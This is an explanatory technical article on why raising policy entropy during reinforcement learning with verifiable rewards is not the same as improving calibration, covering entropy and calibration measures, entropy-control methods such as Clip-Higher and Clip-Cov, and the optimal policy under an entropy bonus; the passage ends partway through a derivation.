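# Why higher policy entropy is not the same as calibrated uncertainty

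## What do policy entropy and calibration each measure?

Policy entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the things it could write next. Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. The now standard way of training models to reason often lowers entropy and worsens calibration at once, so outputs become less varied and wrong answers come with more confidence. Engineers have several techniques for restoring the variety. But because the two quantities are defined differently, more variety is evidence of better calibration only if they reliably move together. Whether they do is a question for theory and experiment.

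### Policies, rewards and entropy collapse

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. For a language model, the actions are individual tokens or, if the whole output is treated as one action, complete responses.

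Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains this policy on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes several responses to each question, and each response receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for that question. A right answer among mostly wrong ones is therefore strongly reinforced, while a group of responses that are all right or all wrong gives no training signal.

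This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer earns as little as a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than declining. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) add in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that the reward also doesn't depend on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. A model can therefore come to give the same wrong answer every time, which looks the same from the outside as knowing the answer.

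Entropy collapse is the rapid fall of policy entropy during this kind of training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, logged it while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised for mathematics. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 training steps and was soon close to zero. *SCARL* (2026) treats entropy collapse as well documented, and *PAEC* (2026) shows the same early drop even under three methods designed to counter it. With PAEC's own method, entropy then levels off at a moderate value, while with plain GRPO it keeps falling.

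Engineers originally worried about this because it limits exploration, not because of calibration. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that writes nearly the same thing every time has little left to learn from. But confidence also rises during the same training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose open model, with GRPO and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. By the end, the model was almost equally confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

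### Entropy, and what gets averaged

Write $\pi(v \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $v$ when the text so far is $s_t$. The next-token entropy at that point is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(v \mid s_t).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.33 nats if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 if they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero if one token has all the probability.

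Policy entropy, the figure that training software usually logs, averages this quantity twice: over the tokens of a response, and then over responses that the model samples to the training questions. In the form that Xu and colleagues give,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right],$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ a sampled response and $|y|$ its length in tokens. The averaging throws a lot away. A thousand tokens at 0.25 nats each give the same figure as 250 tokens at 1 nat and 750 at zero, though the second response has real forks in it and the first has a little looseness everywhere.

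Sequence entropy and answer entropy are related to policy entropy but distinct from it. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses to one question, $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x)$. Answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution over final answers, where responses that end in the same answer count as one outcome.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "policy entropy" over complete responses, which makes it sequence entropy, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) notes that the term commonly covers both sequence entropy and the per-token average. Policy entropy as used here is that average, while sequence entropy is the sum of the token entropies, so for responses of exactly 1,000 tokens, a policy entropy of 0.25 nats corresponds to a sequence entropy of 250 nats.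 Answer entropy can still be zero if all of these varied responses end in the same answer, such as "42".

### Calibration and its scores

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) describes calibration in the usual way, saying that when a model is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. The same must hold at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer can't show whether 80% confidence was appropriate, just as a single rainy day can't show whether an 80% forecast of rain was a good one.

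The commonest summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives twenty answers, ten with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6, and gets six right in each group. The first group has a gap of 0.3 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.15.

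The Brier score for a single answer is the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At confidence 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average over the twenty answers above is 0.285. It would have been 0.24 if the model had reported 0.6 for every answer.

That improvement is expected because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its actual probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, reporting 0.9 gives 0.33, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.40. Damani and colleagues list two other proper scoring rules, the logarithmic and the spherical score.

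Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property, including the plain absolute difference $|q - a|$. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.48 at an honest report of 0.6 but only 0.40 at a report of 1.0, so a forecaster who minimises it will claim certainty whenever the odds are better than even. Sahoo proposes this difference as the penalty in an appendix on how to protect calibration during training. As the appendix observes, the penalty is zero when confidence matches the outcome, but the confidence has to be given before the outcome is known, and in expectation the penalty encourages the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

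Discrimination is separate from calibration and measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.83. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

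Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that reports 0.99 for its right answers and 0.95 for its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, but with the same 60% accuracy its ECE is about 0.37. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a less extreme example, in a comparison of two ways of training a model to report its uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the two methods had ECEs of 3.15% and 33.28% but nearly the same AUROC, at 66.73% and 66.89%.

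The measures are most useful together. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one paragraph, and then asked it for a confidence with each answer. Accuracy was 63.0%, AUROC 0.50, Brier score 0.37 and ECE 0.37. A model would get these scores if it gave a confidence of about 1 after every answer, which would make both the Brier score and the ECE equal the error rate.

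### Where the confidence comes from

All of these scores need a confidence as input, and there are three common places to find one.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, Sahoo takes the largest of the four option letters' probabilities. For free-form answers, one can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Damani and colleagues noticed a problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning text has usually settled the answer before the model reaches the answer line, so copying it out has a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

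Measuring agreement among samples avoids that problem. This involves asking the model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. Yu, Niu and colleagues use a version called semantic entropy, which estimates answer entropy. A second model groups the sampled responses that mean the same thing, and the entropy is computed from the share of responses in each group. If six of eight samples give one answer and two give another, semantic entropy is 0.56 nats. Yu, Niu and colleagues convert this to a confidence of $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, which is 0.57 here.

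The third is verbalised confidence, where the model writes in its response how likely it is to be right. This takes little compute because it needs only one response, but it can be erratic. In one example from Yu, Niu and colleagues, a model trained to verbalise its confidence answered a question eight times. Three of the responses gave the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", each with a different confidence.

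How well calibrated a model appears depends on which of these measures is used. On the HotpotQA answers just described, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and answer-token probabilities had one of 0.72, for the same model. The measured effect of RLVR on calibration also varies. On six datasets outside the training domain, Damani and colleagues found that verbalised ECE rose from 0.40 before RLVR to 0.46 after it. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because confidence was already very high and accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When Yu, Niu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples, RLVR barely changed the average ECE over four datasets: 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, and 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model. RLVR did not fix calibration in any of these results. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration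 does not emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for directly.

### Equal entropy, unequal calibration

Computing any of the entropies above requires only the model and some questions, while computing ECE, a Brier score or AUROC also requires the right answers. Yu, Niu and colleagues reflect this difference by defining uncertainty as a function of the model's predictive distribution and confidence as an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

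Replacing the answer key after an evaluation is finished can change every calibration score, but it leaves all the entropies the same.

The numerical example below illustrates the same point with three invented models. Each model answers the same 100 questions, dividing its probability between two candidate answers on each. Its "favourite" is the candidate with the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability.

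| | Probability on favourite | Answer entropy (nats) | Favourite is right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Model C | 0.99 | 0.06 | 99 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Models A and B have identical entropy on every question, but A is right as often as its probabilities imply, while B is badly overconfident. Their output distributions alone don't show which is which. Model C has almost no entropy left and is perfectly calibrated. Low entropy is a problem only when accuracy is too low to match it. This is one reason why falling entropy during training is weak evidence of overconfidence, since the model might be learning the answers.

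Real models show the same dependence. Yu, Niu and colleagues report that an untrained Llama model, with confidence computed as $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, has an ECE of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.295 on HotpotQA. The model answers 67% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 19% of the HotpotQA questions, and its answers on HotpotQA do not vary enough to reflect the lower accuracy.

### How the two get run together

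Confusion between policy entropy and calibration usually starts with the word "uncertainty". *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes policy entropy as the degree of uncertainty at the current decision point. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) says it quantifies the uncertainty of the model's distribution over the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues go further and write that a smaller token entropy "indicates higher confidence".

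These definitions are correct as information theory. Entropy measures an observer's uncertainty about which token comes next. If a model is equally likely to start a sentence with "So" or "Therefore", the token entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two words, even though there may be no doubt about the mathematics that follows. But readers may take "uncertainty" in its everyday sense, as doubt about whether the answer is right, and the papers' vocabulary does little to prevent this misreading.

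Token entropy does correlate with error, which makes the confusion more forgivable. Yu, Li and Wu trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR methods and compared average token entropy between responses that passed the checker and responses that failed. The failures had higher entropy for all twelve trained models, and the difference remained statistically clear in ten of them when they restricted the comparison to questions with enough responses of both kinds. Entropy can therefore help rank responses by how likely they are to be wrong, but this weak discrimination doesn't establish whether the models are calibrated.

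The word "calibration" has also shifted in meaning. *PAEC* (position-aware entropy calibration) adjusts entropy by applying a penalty when entropy at selected positions falls below a floor. The penalty does not depend on confidence or accuracy. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "metacognitive entropy calibration" for a rule that rescales training updates. The rule measures a response's uncertainty by the average negative log-probability of its tokens, gives confident correct responses extra weight, and reduces the weight of incorrect responses with above-average uncertainty. This rule does use correctness, but the paper also sorts responses into four groups, right or wrong with low or high uncertainty, and describes a model in the group for right answers with low uncertainty as "well-calibrated". A model that put probability 0.99 on everything it wrote, true or false,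 would have all of its correct answers in that group.

Sahoo makes the inference explicit in an appendix, which suggests that an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards higher entropy, "may also serve as a calibration proxy" because it discourages extreme probability on any single token and so works against inflated confidence. Sahoo did not test this, but instead trained Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. The effect of that training on calibration was not statistically significant (ECE went from 0.097 to 0.103, p = 0.38). The suggestion is somewhat plausible in Sahoo's setting, where confidence is the probability of a single option letter, so flattening that distribution lowers confidence directly. In RLVR, an entropy bonus acts on hundreds or thousands of tokens, few of which determine the answer. In either setting, the argument gives no reason for confidence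 to stop falling when it matches accuracy.

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) take more care with this conversion in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* To measure how well entropy tracks correctness across five small open models and six benchmarks, they convert the mean token entropy $H$ of a response into a confidence of $1/(1+H)$, then calculate ECE as usual. They warn that the formula is a convenient decreasing function, not an estimate of the probability of being right, so the resulting ECE does not measure calibration in the standard sense. Entropy depends on vocabulary size and response length, they explain, so values from different models and tasks are not comparable. The scale is also arbitrary, because the confidence changes with the unit of entropy. An entropy of 0.25 nats gives a confidence of 0.80, but the same entropy in bits is 0.36, which gives 0.73.

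Zhao, Chen and Su's results are still informative despite that warning. The surrogate error averaged 0.391 over the thirty combinations of model and benchmark. It was lowest, at 0.018, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, and highest, at 0.899, for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. Because the scale ends at 1, an overconfidence of 0.899 means that the entropy-based confidence was about 0.9 or higher while about 90% or more of the answers were wrong. Averaged over models, the error rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, from 0.110 on GSM8K to 0.632 on AIME 2025. Wrong answers with below-median entropy made up 15% of all responses, ranging from 3% on GSM8K to 31% on AIME 2025.

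## How do training methods raise entropy, and what information do they use?

Entropy doesn't depend on which answers are right, but some methods that raise it use that information. An entropy bonus depends only on the model's own probabilities, while clipping and covariance methods also depend on the rewards. Whether we could expect any of these methods to improve calibration depends on how it uses the rewards. All of them change how much probability particular tokens gain or lose in training, so we start with the effect of a single update.

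### Why entropy falls

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Training changes the logits. Let $p_a$ be the probability of token $a$ at some point in the text, and $\Delta z_a$ the change that an update makes to its logit. Raising one logit slightly changes the entropy $H$ at that point at the rate $-p_a(\log p_a + H)$. Multiplying this rate by $\Delta z_a$ and adding up over the vocabulary, as in the derivation in *CE-GPPO* (2025), gives

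$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim p}\left(\log p_a,\ \Delta z_a\right).$$

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) credits this result to Cui and colleagues (2025). Entropy falls when an update raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it raises the probability of unlikely ones. For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising the second's by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount.

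In RLVR, the rewards set the direction of the update. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward in its group (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation). Training pushes up the tokens of responses with a positive advantage and pushes down the tokens of the others. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the updates into four cases:

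| | Token in a right response | Token in a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Gains probability, entropy falls | Loses probability, entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Gains probability, entropy rises | Loses probability, entropy falls |

A token counts as likely here if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.72 in the two-token example. Entropy collapses when the cases that lower it outweigh the cases that raise it. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is normal for a model that is already good at the task. If the model tends to prefer the responses that earn rewards, log-probability and advantage are positively correlated, so some entropy is lost as the model learns to be right more often.

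The formula is more useful for explaining changes in entropy than for measuring them. Methods that use it estimate the covariance over a whole batch of text. Hao and colleagues compared that estimate with the actual change in entropy at each token while training three Qwen models, and found a rank correlation between 0.04 and 0.08. They attribute this to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.72.

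### The entropy bonus

The oldest intervention adds entropy to the training objective:

$$J = J_{\text{reward}} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t,$$

where $J_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual objective and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second term depends only on the model's next-token distributions. Its size is the same whether the response was right or wrong, and whether the model was unsure about a step in the proof or about where to put a comma.

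The easiest way for a model to increase this entropy bonus is to spread a little probability over many irrelevant tokens, which has little to do with reasoning. Suppose a model puts 0.99 on one token. If the remaining 0.01 goes to a single real alternative, entropy is 0.06 nats. If the model spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in context, entropy is 0.18 nats. The bonus is therefore about three times as large for noise as for one real alternative.

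Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, show that too large an entropy bonus can make a model's output largely meaningless. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40, whereas a coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion. They compared the step-40 checkpoint with the original model on a question from AIME24. The original put nearly all of its probability for the first token on a few sensible words, while the exploded model's distribution was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. The exploded model went on to produce largely meaningless text, with about equally high entropy at almost every token. In the original model, only a small fraction of tokens had high entropy, typically words such as "Once" or "Then" that steer the reasoning.

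This comparison is qualitative and rests on a few displayed examples, but it matters for reading training logs. The exploded model has far higher policy entropy than the original, but its entropy is less informative because it no longer singles out the places where the reasoning could go either way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up over the thousands of tokens in a response, because an odd token makes the next one harder to predict.

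Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that no coefficient makes a fixed global entropy bonus stable. Verma trained a small search agent, built on Qwen3-4B, to answer questions. Without intervention, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. With a small bonus it still collapsed, and with a larger one the output became noise. Verma's explanation is that the pressure on entropy varies during training while the bonus stays fixed, so a value that balances at step 50 can be too weak or too strong a few hundred steps later.

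That is one person's experience with one agent, but a larger sweep found similar problems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training reasoning models with fixed coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. In all four runs, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger coefficients. Yet in an earlier experiment by the same team, from a different starting point, 0.005 had prevented collapse and given better test scores than 0.001. Jiang and colleagues, meanwhile, found 0.001 safe. Since some runs do finish without trouble, "no stable setting" is too strong as a general law, but the practical complaint still holds because nobody can tell in advance which value will work.

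### Adjusting the bonus during training

The Skywork team's answer was to let the coefficient change. At each training step $k$, the program measures the current policy entropy $e_k$ and compares it with a target $e^*$:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le e^* \\ 0 & \text{if } e_k > e^* \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } e_k < e^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } e_k > e^* \end{cases} \qquad c_0 = 0.$$

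Here $\alpha_k$ is the coefficient applied, and $c_k$ is a running value that the program stores. The team used a target entropy of 0.2 and a step size $\Delta$ of 0.005. If entropy is 0.15 for the first three steps, the applied coefficients are 0, 0.005 and 0.010, and the running value reaches 0.015. When entropy rises above 0.2, the bonus switches off immediately and the running value starts to fall.

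This kept entropy in their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally at or above 0.2 through all the stages of training, while its AIME24 score rose steadily. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) directly compares a constant and an adaptive coefficient. With the constant one, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training and responses grew longer with repeated reasoning. The adaptive one prevented both problems, making training more stable and responses shorter, but test scores were similar. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, a method also used in car cruise control, to make the same kind of adjustment more smoothly.

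These methods need a target entropy, just as cruise control needs a target speed. Skywork's target was 0.2. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) sets the target for its adaptive bonus at 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 training questions before training began. Neither target is based on how often the model is wrong, so a model whose accuracy rose from 30% to 80% during training would have the same target throughout.

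### Clip-Higher

Clipping was originally meant to keep the policy from changing too much when GRPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. GRPO tracks the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability when the model produced the batch. In a correct response, GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. In a wrong response, it stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

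*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identifies a side effect of limiting how much an update can raise a token's probability. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token with probability 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore mostly blocks updates that would raise entropy by making unlikely tokens in correct responses more likely. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that hit the limit had an average probability below 0.2.

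Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old token probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, a small difference that compounds over thousands of steps. In DAPO's experiments, this kept entropy up and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. It was one of several changes that together raised the score from 30 to 50. Verma found that Clip-Higher alone delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

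Clip-Higher uses correctness, since the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. But clipping can change entropy even when the rewards contain no information about correctness. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed training with random rewards, which are as likely to be positive as negative whatever the model writes. To first order, such rewards have no average effect on entropy, so only the effects of clipping remain. Clipping at the ceiling lowers entropy and clipping at the floor raises it, provided that most of the probability is on a few tokens, as it is in pretrained models. Real rewards on mathematics questions gave the same pattern, and adjusting the two limits was enough to control entropy. An engineer could therefore raise a model's entropy by tightening the floor and assigning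 rewards at random, without teaching the model anything about its own errors.

Number formats can also affect entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding log-probabilities to BF16, a common 16-bit format, biases the measured ratio upwards, so tokens hit the ceiling too early. When they trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO's clipping on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, entropy collapsed. After they fixed the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, entropy rose rapidly, even though the tasks and the checker were the same.

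### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues also proposed two methods that go after the covariance itself. Both give each token $i$ in a batch a score,

$$c_i = \left(\log \pi_i - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ its advantage, and the bars are averages over the batch. A high score marks an update that contributes strongly to the fall in entropy.

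Clip-Cov randomly picks a few tokens whose scores lie within a chosen range and drops their updates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the original settings as a range of 1 to 5 and a token share of 0.0002, or about 200 tokens in a batch of a million. KL-Cov ranks tokens by score and keeps the updates for the top ones, but adds a penalty on how far the new distribution moves from the old, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses KL-Cov with the top 0.02% of tokens and a penalty coefficient of 1.

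These scores use the most information of any method so far, since they combine the model's probabilities with the size and sign of the advantage. But a likely token in a right response can score highly, and so can an unlikely token in a wrong response, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Clip-Cov may therefore stop the model from becoming surer of a right step or from making a wrong one less likely. These effects are interchangeable for entropy but quite different for calibration, and which one would improve calibration depends on how confident the model already was.

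Results with Clip-Cov are mixed. Verma's final version combined it with Clip-Higher, and entropy oscillated less and less before settling in a healthy range. Its best validation result came at step 750. Yu, Li and Wu ran Clip-Cov on a 7-billion-parameter model for much longer, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses ran into the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the failure almost every response was wrong, so most updates contained neither a reward signal nor any token for Clip-Cov to act on. Verma warns that a fix can look like a solution if it lasts as long as the test, and this may also be true of Clip-Cov.

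### Holding entropy at a target

Petrenko and colleagues combine the ideas of covariance and a target. Their first method, REPO, changes the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta\left(\log \pi - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi]\right).$$

REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones, which weakens the covariance that drives entropy down. In the tested version, $\beta$ is a scale factor $\zeta$ times the absolute advantage. A controller doubles $\zeta$ whenever entropy is below its value at the first iteration and halves it whenever entropy is above that value. If $\zeta$ gets small enough, it changes sign and the method pushes entropy down. Another version of REPO is provably equivalent to an entropy bonus but takes less compute.

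Their second method, ADAPO, adjusts the ceiling in Clip-Higher instead. The allowance starts at 0.28 above the old probability. ADAPO multiplies the allowance by 1.05 when entropy is below its initial value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, and keeps the allowance between 0.20 and 0.32.

Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, apply an entropy threshold during the update. Their method averages the entropy of the 20% of tokens in a response with the highest entropy. If the response earned a positive advantage and this average is too low, the update rescales the logits as if the model were more certain than it is, which by their analysis pushes it to explore. They prove, under some assumptions, that entropy then stays above a fixed floor.

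There is good evidence that this kind of control helps exploration. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, models trained with plain GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify, GRPO and DAPO. The clearest demonstration came from training the same model on two tasks in turn, competition mathematics and AppWorld. In either order, models trained with GRPO on the first task did poorly on the second because they had little variety left to learn from, whereas models trained with REPO still learned well.

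Raising entropy isn't the only way to get good scores. Petrenko and colleagues' best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from a method with no entropy control. It uses each batch for a single update, which avoids much of the collapse. Yu, Li and Wu found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy across methods. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues compared several interventions on five mathematics benchmarks, taking the most common of many sampled answers. Their baseline averaged 48.7%, the stable entropy bonus 49.2%, Clip-Cov 48.2% and KL-Cov 49.5%. Their own method, SIREN, scored much higher, at 54.6%. It applies the entropy bonus to a few plausible tokens at a few high-entropy positions and anchors the bonus to the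 initial entropy.

### What the methods do with correctness

| Method | Information it uses | What it changes | When its effect stops or reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Token probabilities | Adds a push towards a uniform distribution | Never, with a fixed coefficient |
| Adaptive bonus | Token probabilities, average entropy | The strength of that push | Entropy passes the target |
| Clip-Higher | Probability ratios, sign of the advantage | How far unlikely tokens can rise on one batch | The ratio reaches the higher ceiling |
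| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Log-probabilities, advantages | Drops or restrains a few updates | Clip-Cov: no token scores in range; KL-Cov: no fixed point |
| REPO | Log-probabilities, advantages, average entropy | The size of each advantage | Entropy passes its initial value |
| ADAPO | Ratios, sign of the advantage, average entropy | The clipping ceiling | Entropy passes its initial value |

The rewards contain information that calibration needs. If four of sixteen responses to a question are right, the training program can estimate the model's success rate on that question at 25%. GRPO converts this into an advantage of 1.73 for each right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the first-order effect of a sampled token on entropy is this advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the model's probabilities. The reward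 sets the direction and strength of each update. The interventions leave the update unchanged, shrink it or block it, but none of them compares the 25% success rate with the model's confidence.

Training also doesn't settle at the point where policy entropy matches calibrated uncertainty. The advantages are zero only when all sixteen responses are right or all are wrong, and the controllers adjust entropy toward a target that an engineer chose or measured beforehand. A fixed entropy bonus does define an optimal policy, but the coefficient determines how spread out that policy is, and engineers choose the coefficient to keep training stable.

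None of the methods in the table includes a term that, like the Brier score, is optimized when confidence matches accuracy. Models A and B from the earlier example have the same entropy, so an entropy bonus, fixed or adaptive, would push both equally hard, even though only B is overconfident.

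## Does the best policy under an entropy bonus express what the model believes?

The best policy under an entropy bonus generally does not express what the model believes. With a fixed bonus on sequence entropy, that policy gives each response a probability that depends on its expected reward and on the coefficient of the bonus. If there are exactly two possible answers and the coefficient is well chosen, these probabilities come close to the model's beliefs. But they can be far from those beliefs if one answer can be worded in more ways than the other.

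### The optimal policy

Let $R(y)$ be the expected reward of response $y$ to some question, and let $b$ be the coefficient of the bonus. The best policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - b\,\bigl(\log \pi(y) + 1\bigr) + \lambda = 0.$$

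So $\log\pi(y)$ equals $R(y)/b$ plus a constant that is the same for every response, and

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\exp(R(y)/b)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(R(y')/b)}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If one response earns 0.1 more than another on average, it is 2.7 times as likely at $b = 0.1$ and $e^{100}$ times as likely (more than $10^{43}$) at $b = 0.001$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the second calculation for a common setting of a related penalty and notes that an entropy bonus has the same problem.

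With RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives every right response to a training question the same probability, which is $e^{1/b}$ times that of each wrong response. These probabilities don't depend on how uncertain the model was before training.

### With a reference model

Many training programs also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient $\kappa$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same derivation then gives

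$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(R(y)/\kappa).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the best policy under a KL penalty as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the base policy gives every possible response the same probability. This follows from an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a term for how likely the trained policy's responses are under the base policy.

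GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two responses under this optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\kappa}.$$

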